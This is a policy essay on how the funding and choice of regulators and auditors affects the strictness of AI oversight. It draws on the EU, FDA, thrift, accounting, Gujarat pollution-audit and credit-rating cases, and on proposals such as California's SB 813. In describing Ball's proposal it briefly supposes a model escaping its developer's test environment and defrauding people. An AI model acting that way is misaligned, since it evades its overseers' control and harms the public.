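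Some pressure on a regulator is unrelated to its funding. Large developers must send DIGIT a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to a different schedule. DWT suggests that its clients consider asking to report less often. Such an agreement would be legal and sometimes sensible, but outsiders would struggle to tell if DIGIT agreed too readily, because the summaries and the developers' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. They will depend largely on DIGIT's own annual report, which starts in 2028 and must present incidents in anonymised form.

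New York has a check on DIGIT if it is reluctant to act against developers. The attorney general, who is elected and runs a separate office, brings the lawsuits. A developer's first violation can cost it as much as $1 million, and any later one can cost three times that. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November, EconoTimes reports. However, incident reports go first to DIGIT, which must consider passing them to the attorney general but doesn't have to do so.

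### Europe's dispute over the formula

Two companies have already fought a compulsory levy under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates how online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. Since 2023, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has charged a yearly fee to services it designates as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act isn't an AI law, but AI products can reach that threshold. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly European users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025.

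The Commission estimates the cost of supervision for the coming year and divides it among the services in proportion to their monthly users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net profit for the previous financial year. If a provider's share exceeds this cap, the Commission divides the excess among the other providers.

The first year's fees came to about €45 million, of which Meta owed about €11 million and TikTok €3.9 million. Meta seems to have paid the maximum, because the cap of 0.05% of its $23.2 billion profit in 2022 was $11.6 million, or roughly €11 million at the time. Amazon lost $2.7 billion that year, so its cap was zero. Meta complained that a company with many users could pay nothing because it had made a loss, while others made up the difference.

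The choice of formula can matter more to a payer than the size of the budget. Here a supervisor that costs $20 million a year has three invented developers to charge:

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $380 billion | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| Users | 400 million | 400 million | 200 million |
| Profit | $100 billion | None (loss) | None (loss) |
| Fee if all pay equally | $6.7 million | $6.7 million | $6.7 million |
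| Fee by revenue | $19 million | $0.75 million | $0.25 million |
| Fee by users | $8 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| Fee by users, with the EU's profit cap | $20 million | $0 | $0 |

The last row would be a problem for AI oversight. OpenAI lost billions of dollars in 2025, so a profit cap could exempt one of the companies that most needs supervision and leave Google paying much of the bill. New York can still choose how to set its levy. Charging by revenue would concentrate the payments among a few companies, as it does at FINRA, but Developer A couldn't withdraw its $19 million without leaving the market.

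Meta and TikTok challenged their fees before the EU's General Court. TikTok's lawyers argued that the Commission had counted people twice if they used both a phone and a laptop. Both companies also objected that the Commission had based the fee cap on the whole corporate group's profits. The Commission's lawyer answered that the group's resources are available to pay the fee.

On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions for both companies, but on a narrower ground. The Commission had set out its user-counting method in the decisions that told each company what to pay. The judges held that the count was an essential part of the fee, so the method belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block. They left the duty to pay intact. They also kept the annulled decisions in force for up to twelve months after the judgments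 became final, so the Commission could replace the method lawfully without first returning the money.

The Commission therefore had to replace the counting method through a delegated act. The rules dividing the levy by users and capping it by profit are in the Digital Services Act itself, and the judgments didn't change them. The companies won a better procedure, and perhaps a chance to argue for a different count, but not a way to deprive their supervisor of funds. Six weeks after the judgments, the Commission announced preliminary findings that both companies had broken the Act's rules on giving researchers access to data. This is only modest evidence that the lawsuits hadn't made the Commission cautious, because it had opened those investigations long before the judgments.

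Britain bases its fee on revenue. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom charges companies whose services covered by the Act bring in at least £250 million a year worldwide, unless their related British revenue is below £10 million. A loss-making platform can therefore owe a fee in Britain but none in the EU. Ofcom must work out which revenue comes from the services it regulates, though it doesn't need to count users. If a company puts the same AI model into a search engine, an office suite and a chatbot, attributing the revenue could also lead to legal disputes.

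### The American drug regulator's fees expire every five years

The best-studied industry fees pay for drug reviews in the United States. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies that apply to sell a new medicine. Patients and companies wanted faster reviews, and the FDA needed more reviewers. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. Fees now fund roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

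A single drug company has little power over this arrangement. It has to pay to apply, and the FDA keeps the fee even if it rejects the drug. Fees also don't replace public money entirely, because the FDA may collect them only if it keeps spending a minimum amount of its appropriation on drug review.

The companies have more power as a group, because the law authorising the fees lapses every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate with the industry's trade associations over how much companies will pay and what the agency will do with the money. The FDA then sends the resulting commitments to Congress in a letter. Patient groups and the public can comment and attend meetings, but they don't take part in the main negotiation. Congress can change the deal, but it has a strong reason not to when the alternative is laying off thousands of reviewers. In 2022 the renewal became law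 on 30 September, the day the old fees expired.

The FDA promised quick decisions in these letters. It aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. For many new drugs, that period starts after an initial 60-day check. For years the deal also restricted how the FDA could spend the fees. Until 2002 it couldn't use them to monitor the safety of drugs already on the market, and until 2007 it could do so only for a limited period after approval. This earmarking favoured the industry by directing its fees towards getting drugs approved rather than towards monitoring that might lead to their withdrawal.

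*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested whether the deadlines affected the quality of the FDA's decisions. It compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and those drugs had more problems after approval. In the first published figures, their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to about 28. FDA staff then found errors in the data, and the researchers had to publish corrections.

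*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines can cut short the discussion at the end of a review, when reviewers would otherwise settle their remaining doubts.

The FDA's deadlines are a more likely cause of these mistakes than any sale of approvals. The company has already paid, so the agency gains nothing when a reviewer approves a bad drug, and a rejection meets the deadline as well as an approval does. A tax-funded agency with the same deadlines might make the same mistakes. The fees matter because they gave the industry a chance to bargain for the deadlines.

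The overall harm also looks smaller than the comparison around deadlines might suggest. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, a 2002 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only from about 3.1% to about 3.5%. Delays can also kill people by keeping effective drugs from them. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with an extreme upper limit of 56,000 years lost to drugs that the FDA later withdrew. These gains are economic values converted into years of life, so they are less certain than they sound, but the fees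 probably did more good than harm.

The benefits of faster review may not carry over to AI. A faster drug review gets a treatment to people who are already ill. Faster approval of a frontier model also has benefits, but an early mistake could affect people who never chose to use it. Companies racing to release models would have a strong incentive to bargain for a review shorter than the 30 days Hassabis proposed. They would have leverage if the reviewer's fees could be renewed only with their agreement every few years. New York's levy has no expiry date, which is a considerable advantage over the FDA's fees.

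### Washington Mutual could have changed its regulator

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) is the usual example of a regulator that served the firms that paid it. From 1989 it supervised American savings banks, known as thrifts, and was funded by the fees it charged them. Washington Mutual paid the most, supplying 12% to 15% of the agency's income. The bank failed in September 2008 with about $307 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history.

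*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a Senate subcommittee report, traces how the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised Washington Mutual. Between 2004 and 2008, OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank, many of them in its lending. Their superiors took no formal enforcement action until 2008, and until early that year they kept the bank's overall rating at 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In an email that summer, OTS director John Reich called Washington Mutual "my largest constituent".

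Washington Mutual had to pay fees to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) only while it remained a thrift. It could have applied to become an ordinary national bank, which would have given it a different regulator. The threat that it would leave was realistic, since Countrywide, one of the country's biggest mortgage lenders, had switched from a national bank regulator to the OTS in 2007 and begun paying its fees there.

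The OTS also charged by a schedule of rates that rose with a thrift's assets, so its income depended on how many large thrifts it supervised. When one left, the agency either lost the money or raised its rates for the rest, which gave them a reason to leave as well. Under New York's formula, by contrast, the department divides the same cost among fewer companies when a payer leaves.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which pays depositors when a bank fails, also gets its money from banks, through insurance premiums. Yet its officials pressed the OTS to give Washington Mutual a worse rating, and the OTS resisted. The bank would have owed the FDIC premiums whichever charter it held, and the FDIC stood to pay for a collapse. Whether the bank could leave an agency and whether that agency would bear the losses seem to explain the two agencies' behaviour better than the bank funding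 they shared.

Fees were not the only influence on the OTS. In 2003 its director, James Gilleran, posed for photographers with a chainsaw over a stack of paper that represented regulations. Reich, then an FDIC official, stood beside him with garden shears. Officials who favor cutting regulation can be lenient without a financial reason. Congress decided that the OTS was beyond repair, abolished it in the 2010 financial reform law, and gave most of its work to the regulator of national banks, which also charges fees.

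A single collapse can't show whether fees or bad judgment made a regulator lenient. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) compares many American banks. Large banks pay more in fees but also differ from small ones in many other ways, so the paper uses details of the regulators' fee schedules to separate the effect of fees from the effect of size. It finds that regulators were more lenient towards banks that paid more in fees, and that those banks took more risk. This is evidence that fees can affect supervision without a scandal or an explicit threat. However, American banks can choose among regulators, and the finding may not apply where firms have no such choice.

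*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to an experiment. State and federal examiners took turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so neither the bank nor the examiner chose the timing. Federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to lower a bank's rating. State banking departments depend largely on fees from the banks they charter and lose a bank's fees if it switches to a federal charter, while the federal agencies didn't charge these banks for examinations. That fits the view that fees cause leniency. But state officials also worry more about credit in the local economy and often have less experienced staff, and the paper attributes only some of the differences between states to industry influence.

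The lesson for AI is to avoid letting developers choose their overseer. New York already allows a limited choice. DIGIT may designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as its own, which developers can then follow for safety incidents. Unlike Washington Mutual, they would still have to pay their share in New York and send DIGIT copies of their reports. A future federal law that let companies choose between a state office and a federal one, and pay their fee to whichever they chose, would recreate the OTS's weakness.

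### Accounting rules: from gifts to a fee

Some of the evidence in favour of levies comes from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private organisation that has written the rules for American companies' accounts since 1973. For almost thirty years, before it had a levy, the foundation behind it sold publications and asked accounting firms and companies for donations. Those who had to follow the rules could therefore decide each year whether to support the board.

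In 2001 the board's London-based international counterpart was seeking money in the same way. Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, chaired its trustees and asked the energy company Enron for $500,000 over five years. That February David Duncan, who led the audit of Enron at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, wrote to a colleague that Enron's chief accounting officer was inclined to give. But the officer first wanted to know whether the gift would bring Enron any formal or informal access to the rule-making process, Duncan wrote in the email.

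Senator Carl Levin made the email public in February 2002, two months after Enron went bankrupt in an accounting scandal. The email is second-hand evidence of what one donor hoped for. It doesn't show that Volcker or anyone else offered access, or that Enron's money would have changed a rule. But the trustees had no way to tell a donor who wanted sound accounts from one who wanted influence, because their donations would have looked the same.

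Later that year, Congress removed the problem for the American board through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which replaced the donations with a compulsory fee on companies listed in the United States. The board's foundation draws up a budget, the SEC reviews the fee each year, and all but the smallest companies pay in proportion to their market value. Because thousands of companies pay, even the most valuable one supplies only a small share of the money. The international board has no power to tax and still gets part of its money from voluntary contributions, including from the largest accounting firms, although some countries now collect their share through levies.

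An AI regulator can charge the same kind of fee, but it would have far fewer large developers to charge. If New York has half a dozen, a few of them will supply most of the money whatever formula it uses. They will also find it easier to agree on what to ask of the legislature than several thousand companies would. A levy on the much larger group of businesses that use AI would spread the cost, but many of them would be paying for oversight of products they don't make and might well object.

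The accounting board's conduct changed after 2002, though the fee may not be the reason. In 1993 the board proposed that companies record stock options (rights to buy shares at a set price) as an expense when granting them to employees, which would have lowered reported profits, especially in Silicon Valley. Companies protested, the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge the board to drop the idea, and the board settled for disclosure in footnotes. In December 2004, with the compulsory fee in place, it required companies to record the expense.

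The compulsory fee meant that donors could no longer withdraw their funding, but that may not be why the board became more willing to defy them. The decisive pressure in 1994 had come from Congress and the SEC, and the fee did nothing to restrain either of them. Enron's collapse had also made it much harder to argue in public for flattering accounts. Companies still lobbied against the new rule, and in July 2004 the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 to restrict it. The bill died in the Senate, and the companies that had lobbied for it continued to pay the board's fee.

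## Does a judge decide differently when the judged firm chooses and pays it?

The compulsory fee that Congress created in 2002 funds the people who write American accounting rules, but each listed company still hires and pays the auditor who checks whether it has followed them. Anyone who wants private firms to check AI developers has to decide whether the developers should hire and pay those firms themselves.

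A company that hires an auditor both chooses and pays it. These two powers usually go together, but a company can have one without the other. A drug company pays the FDA to review a medicine but can't choose a different US reviewer. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but each company decides whether to give METR access.

### What strictness costs an assessor

Suppose twenty AI companies each need a safety certificate every year and pay $500,000 for it. Two assessors have ten clients each, so each earns $5 million a year. Each has two clients that deserve to fail. One assessor is strict and fails them, while the other passes everybody. The next year, the two failed companies move to the lenient assessor, along with three others that would probably have passed but don't want to risk failing. The strict assessor now earns $2.5 million and the lenient one $7.5 million.

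The strict assessor has lost half its income by failing two companies, though nobody offered a bribe and no fee depended on a result. In this example, the loss comes entirely from the companies' power to choose their assessor. If the companies still paid but a public agency assigned each of them to an assessor, both assessors would earn $5 million whatever they reported. If a foundation paid for every assessment but the companies still chose, the strict assessor would lose the same $2.5 million. Payment can also put pressure on an assessor when a company can haggle over the fee, delay it or offer something extra on the side.

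A reputation for honesty could have the opposite effect. If insurers trusted only the strict assessor's certificates, sound companies would have a reason to pay more for one. Economists have measured which effect is stronger in a few real markets.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired a certified private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The safeguards were that an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report.

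Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants under the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

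- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. That covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

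Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reports with reality in both groups. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously in the range from 75% to 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking too clean:

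| Particle readings just below the limit | In auditors' reports | In the colleges' rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, but some remained, as the remaining gap between 39% and 14% shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

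About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because better audits changed behaviour mainly where the board was likely to act on them. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

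The size of this second effect is less certain than the size of the effect on false reports. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the effect, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the plants had records of violations.

### What the trial can't separate

The trial changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and whether anybody checked the auditor's work all at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice away from the plants. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

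When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The rechecks may have had an effect too, since auditors who had recently been rechecked at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at such plants afterwards. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

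Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor might keep the higher pay or return it to the client without doing better work. If the plant can still choose its auditor, the auditor has a reason to seem lenient even with rechecks. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work will still skip it. This is economic reasoning, not a result of the experiment, but it fits the old system's record, in which the threat of losing a certificate hadn't stopped widespread false reporting.

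Gujarat has since adopted part of the package. The board approved the reforms in 2012, but the court didn't consent until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee, so plants still pay their auditors but no longer choose them. The board left out the independent rechecks, and *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (3ie, 2019) reports that officials were still only reading through the audit reports four years later. Nobody gave a reason, though 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The trial's 80% figure doesn't apply to Gujarat's current system, which would be a good test of whether random assignment works without rechecks.

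### When bond issuers began to pay

Evidence from credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P followed in July 1974.

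For four years, Moody's and S&P rated many of the same bonds while different people paid them. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, Moody's rated the same bond higher than S&P did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's ratings served as a benchmark, a general improvement in the bonds can't explain the change.

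The average increase was small, about a fifth of a rating category, but it saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. The increase appeared only on bonds that gave S&P a stronger motive to raise ratings, because their issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had merely changed its methods, the ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

Even here, payment isn't completely separate from choice, because a company that pays for a rating can threaten not to buy the next one. But issuers had few other agencies to turn to. *Is there a relationship benefit in credit ratings* (2011) describes the American corporate bond market as highly concentrated, which may be why the effect was modest.

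Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them, and interpreted the rise in ratings as a sign that they had become more informative. Issuers may share more of what they know with an agency they pay, though the agency may also give them the benefit of the doubt.

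Charging investors can also bias ratings, because an investor who already owns a bond wants it to have a good grade. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), a paying client's position biased the ratings that participants gave. Professional investors can correct for some bias. According to Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, they demand higher interest when an agency paid by the issuer grades a bond more generously than one paid by investors. They can do this because they have two ratings to compare, whereas users of an AI model with a single safety certificate have no second opinion.

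### The 2008 crisis and the reform that didn't happen

The damage was much greater for mortgage securities, which banks built by bundling thousands of home loans. A few investment banks brought the rating agencies a large share of this business and could take the next deal to another agency. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those given that grade in 2006.

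The agencies' models also assumed that house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country at once, as did many people with no fee at stake. But there is evidence that commercial interests affected ratings too. Duflo and colleagues cite research finding that, at one agency, the team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that sold ratings. In Treasury & Risk's *Big spenders rank higher* (2011), the researcher Jess Cornaggia says that inflated ratings were most common in the kinds of securities that earned the agencies the most. The study used Moody's data, and S&P objected to extending its conclusions to other agencies.

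Reformers tried to change how issuers paid credit rating agencies before they tried to change who chose the agency. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that a bank could no longer collect several opinions and pay only for the one it liked, but the bank could still decide which agency to hire.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign an agency to each new security of this kind, much as Gujarat's software assigns auditors. The final law replaced the board with an SEC study. The SEC completed it in 2012, held a public discussion the next year and never set up an assignment system, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies. The Gujarat researchers wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire its own auditor, so the lack of a precedent may have been part of the difficulty.

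### Who picks the evaluators of AI models?

Evaluators of the leading AI models get their money from different places in 2026. Apollo Research charges developers, METR and AVERI rely mainly on donors, and taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute and CAISI.

How evaluators gain access varies much less. Developers generally decide which evaluator sees an unreleased model, for how long, and which internal records it gets. An evaluator that refuses company money can therefore still lose its next invitation, like the strict assessor that a foundation pays but the companies choose.

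Developers have less room to shop around than Gujarat's factories did, because few organisations can test a frontier model. An evaluator known to be lenient would also be little use to a company trying to reassure the public. Duflo and colleagues think concentrated markets give auditors better reasons to be accurate, and even in Gujarat they found some sign that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They add that American experience shows concentration isn't enough without regulation. But if an evaluator works with six developers and one stops inviting it, it loses a sixth of its work and perhaps its only access to that company's models.

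### Licensed overseers that developers choose

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government license private bodies to oversee AI developers. A developer that opted in by choosing one of these bodies and meeting its safety standard would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. It could still face a lawsuit if a model escaped from the developer's test environment and began defrauding people.

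Ball prefers this to relying on the courts, where juries award very different sums for similar injuries and only about half the money reaches the victims. He compares AI developers with telephone companies, which don't have to compensate victims when a fraudster uses the phone. The comparison has limits, because a developer can train its model to refuse a dangerous request and a telephone company can't do the equivalent with a call.

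He also wants several private bodies instead of one regulator. Nobody yet knows the best way to oversee frontier AI, and several bodies could try different methods and compete on cost and technical standards. This is a serious argument for variety, but a developer that can choose its overseer, and receives legal protection for passing, has a strong reason to choose a lenient one. Savings banks had a similar choice of regulator before 2008.

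Ball anticipates a race towards leniency. His main safeguard is that the government would audit the private bodies and could revoke their licences if they ignored violations. A developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would also lose its legal protection. These are serious penalties, but Gujarat's auditors also risked losing their certificates, and that threat had little effect until somebody measured the pollution again. A licensing agency would therefore need to be able to repeat some of the private bodies' tests, which would require much of the expert staff that the proposal was meant to spare it.

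### What California enacted

California's Senate Bill 813 originally resembled Ball's proposal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave developers immunity from civil lawsuits if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified their model. To guard against leniency, that version required certifiers to be financially independent and limited each designation to three years, according to Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*. Fathom (2026), an advocacy group where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the proposal, sponsored the bill.

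The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 offers developers much less and requires much less of them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), grants no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. No developer has to hire an auditor. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", the auditors it judges competent to assess AI risks.

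The law lets an organisation charge the developer it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but bars it from agreeing to terms that make the payment depend on the result. In the example of the two assessors, no fee depended on a result either, and the strict one still lost half its business. The reference to market rates is not very reassuring, since the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for the measurements.

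The law lets a developer hire any designated organisation. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register and bars unregistered firms from auditing AI, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. That should keep out the least competent auditors, but developers will still choose freely among the rest. The agency's criteria must cover conflicts of interest, so it could, for example, limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one developer. Each designated organisation must also report changes in its funding every year, which gives outsiders some chance of spotting financial dependence. On 18 November Newsom published a roadmap for carrying out the state's new AI laws, which Fathom (2026) welcomed as reflecting many of Fathom's own recommendations.

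Other legislatures are moving in the same direction:

- Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. This raises the stakes of who chooses, because a company that can't skip an audit has more reason to look for an easy one.
- Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors, and lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027.
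- In Congress, members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which Fathom (2026) calls the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first.

### A fund between the companies and their assessors

The proposal closest to the Gujarat trial is the AI Assessment Fund, which Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie described in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding companies together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

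Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Six companies paying $10 million each would supply $60 million a year, more than five times CAISI's budget. Contributions would rise automatically as companies built more.

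The formula would probably cause disputes like those over the European Union's fee. A developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company has little capital spending and might owe very little, while the cloud company owed a lot. Companies would also have to decide which of their data centres counted as being for general-purpose AI.

The proposal would also require assessors to have a record of relevant work and good internal security. They would rotate away from a company after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel, and the fund would punish a company that retaliated. Rotation has a drawback, because a new assessor needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields such as financial auditing.

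| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who checks the assessor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant | The board, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat trial, 2009–2010 | A central pool | The researchers, at random | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Gujarat since 2015 | The plant, at a fixed fee | Software, at random | Board officials, on paper (as of 2019) |
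| California's SB 813 | The developer | The developer | Up to the state agency |
| AI Assessment Fund (proposed) | Developers, through the fund | The fund | A second reviewer |

The fund's greatest weakness is that companies would join voluntarily. A developer that disliked its assessor could stop contributing, as any member of the planned Standards Authority could, whereas a plant in Gujarat risked closure if it refused its assigned auditor. The fund also couldn't make a developer open its unreleased models to assessors. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will charge less to cover models that pass an assessment and that liability laws will make insurance worth buying. Companies would then have a reason to stay, but legislators would have to strengthen the same liability that Ball wants to limit.

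Checking AI assessors would also be harder than in Gujarat, where an engineering college could take another sample from the same chimney and compare the two readings. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. If two teams disagreed about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, one team might have been lenient, or it might have used different prompts, computing time or standards for what counts as help. A fund could still pay a second team to repeat a random share of the tests with the same methods. That would catch an assessor who had skipped the work, which seems to have been common in Gujarat, but it would be less useful against one who had chosen easy tests.

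## Does taxpayer funding free a public body from AI companies?

The AI Assessment Fund would shrink whenever a company stopped contributing. No AI company can withhold the budget of a body funded by general taxation, but politicians can, and they can also change the body's purpose or close it.

Taxpayer funding doesn't end a public body's dependence on AI companies. The American and British governments' testers still need developers to give them access to models before release. In September 2026, the British institute reportedly lost pre-release access to new models from two of the most important developers, although its budget was secure.

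### Who can cut public money

An appropriation is public money that a legislature grants to a body, usually for one year. If Congress has not passed appropriations by 1 October, when the US fiscal year begins, it normally passes a stopgap that lets agencies keep spending at roughly the old rate but rarely lets them start anything new. Without one, much of the government shuts down.

CAISI, the federal testing centre, got its 2026 appropriation in January, more than three months into the fiscal year. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes Congress's explanatory statement, which gave "no less than" $55 million to AI research at NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, but only "up to" $10 million to CAISI itself. Because the $10 million was a maximum, officials could have given CAISI much less without departing from the wording.

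Officials can also hold up money after the vote. Gates and Szakal's timeline includes an executive branch review of NIST's spending plan for 2026, after the appropriation had become law. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or don't spend their money. The foundation campaigns for research funding, so it isn't neutral, but senators seem to share the concern, since their draft bills add reporting requirements.

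Britain plans further ahead. The Treasury's 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets until March 2029. Parliament still approves spending every year, but a government with a majority can expect to win that vote. But each budget covers a whole department, and a minister can usually move money within it. The European Union sets spending limits for seven years at a time, which all member states must agree to, and adopts a yearly budget within those limits. In both systems, an individual office's funding is less secure than the total budget.

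A legislature can also give a body permanent funding by statute. Opponents then need a majority to change the law, whereas under yearly appropriations they may only need to block a bill. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has tested this method more thoroughly than any AI body has.

### What the three AI bodies get

The American, British and European bodies differ in size and even more in their legal powers:

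| | CAISI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $11 million in fiscal 2026 | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About €46.5 million at its start, from existing programmes |
| Staff | Part of a NIST AI programme with 93 posts | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Legal footing | No statute of its own as of June 2026 | A directorate of a government department | Part of the European Commission |
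| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal power to demand it for models on the EU market |

The British institute's regular budget is roughly eight times CAISI's at current exchange rates. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a new £120 million, which would cover almost two more years at the present rate. Only some of the AI Office's large staff examine frontier models, because many promote AI research and investment or work on other parts of the EU's AI Act.

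The White House wants CAISI to grow. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks for $27 million (the agency's later slides say $28 million) and 34 new posts across the AI programme. It requests no increase for any other programme and would cut quantum research by about a third. NIST's total would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million, though much of that drop comes from removing one-off projects that members of Congress had added.

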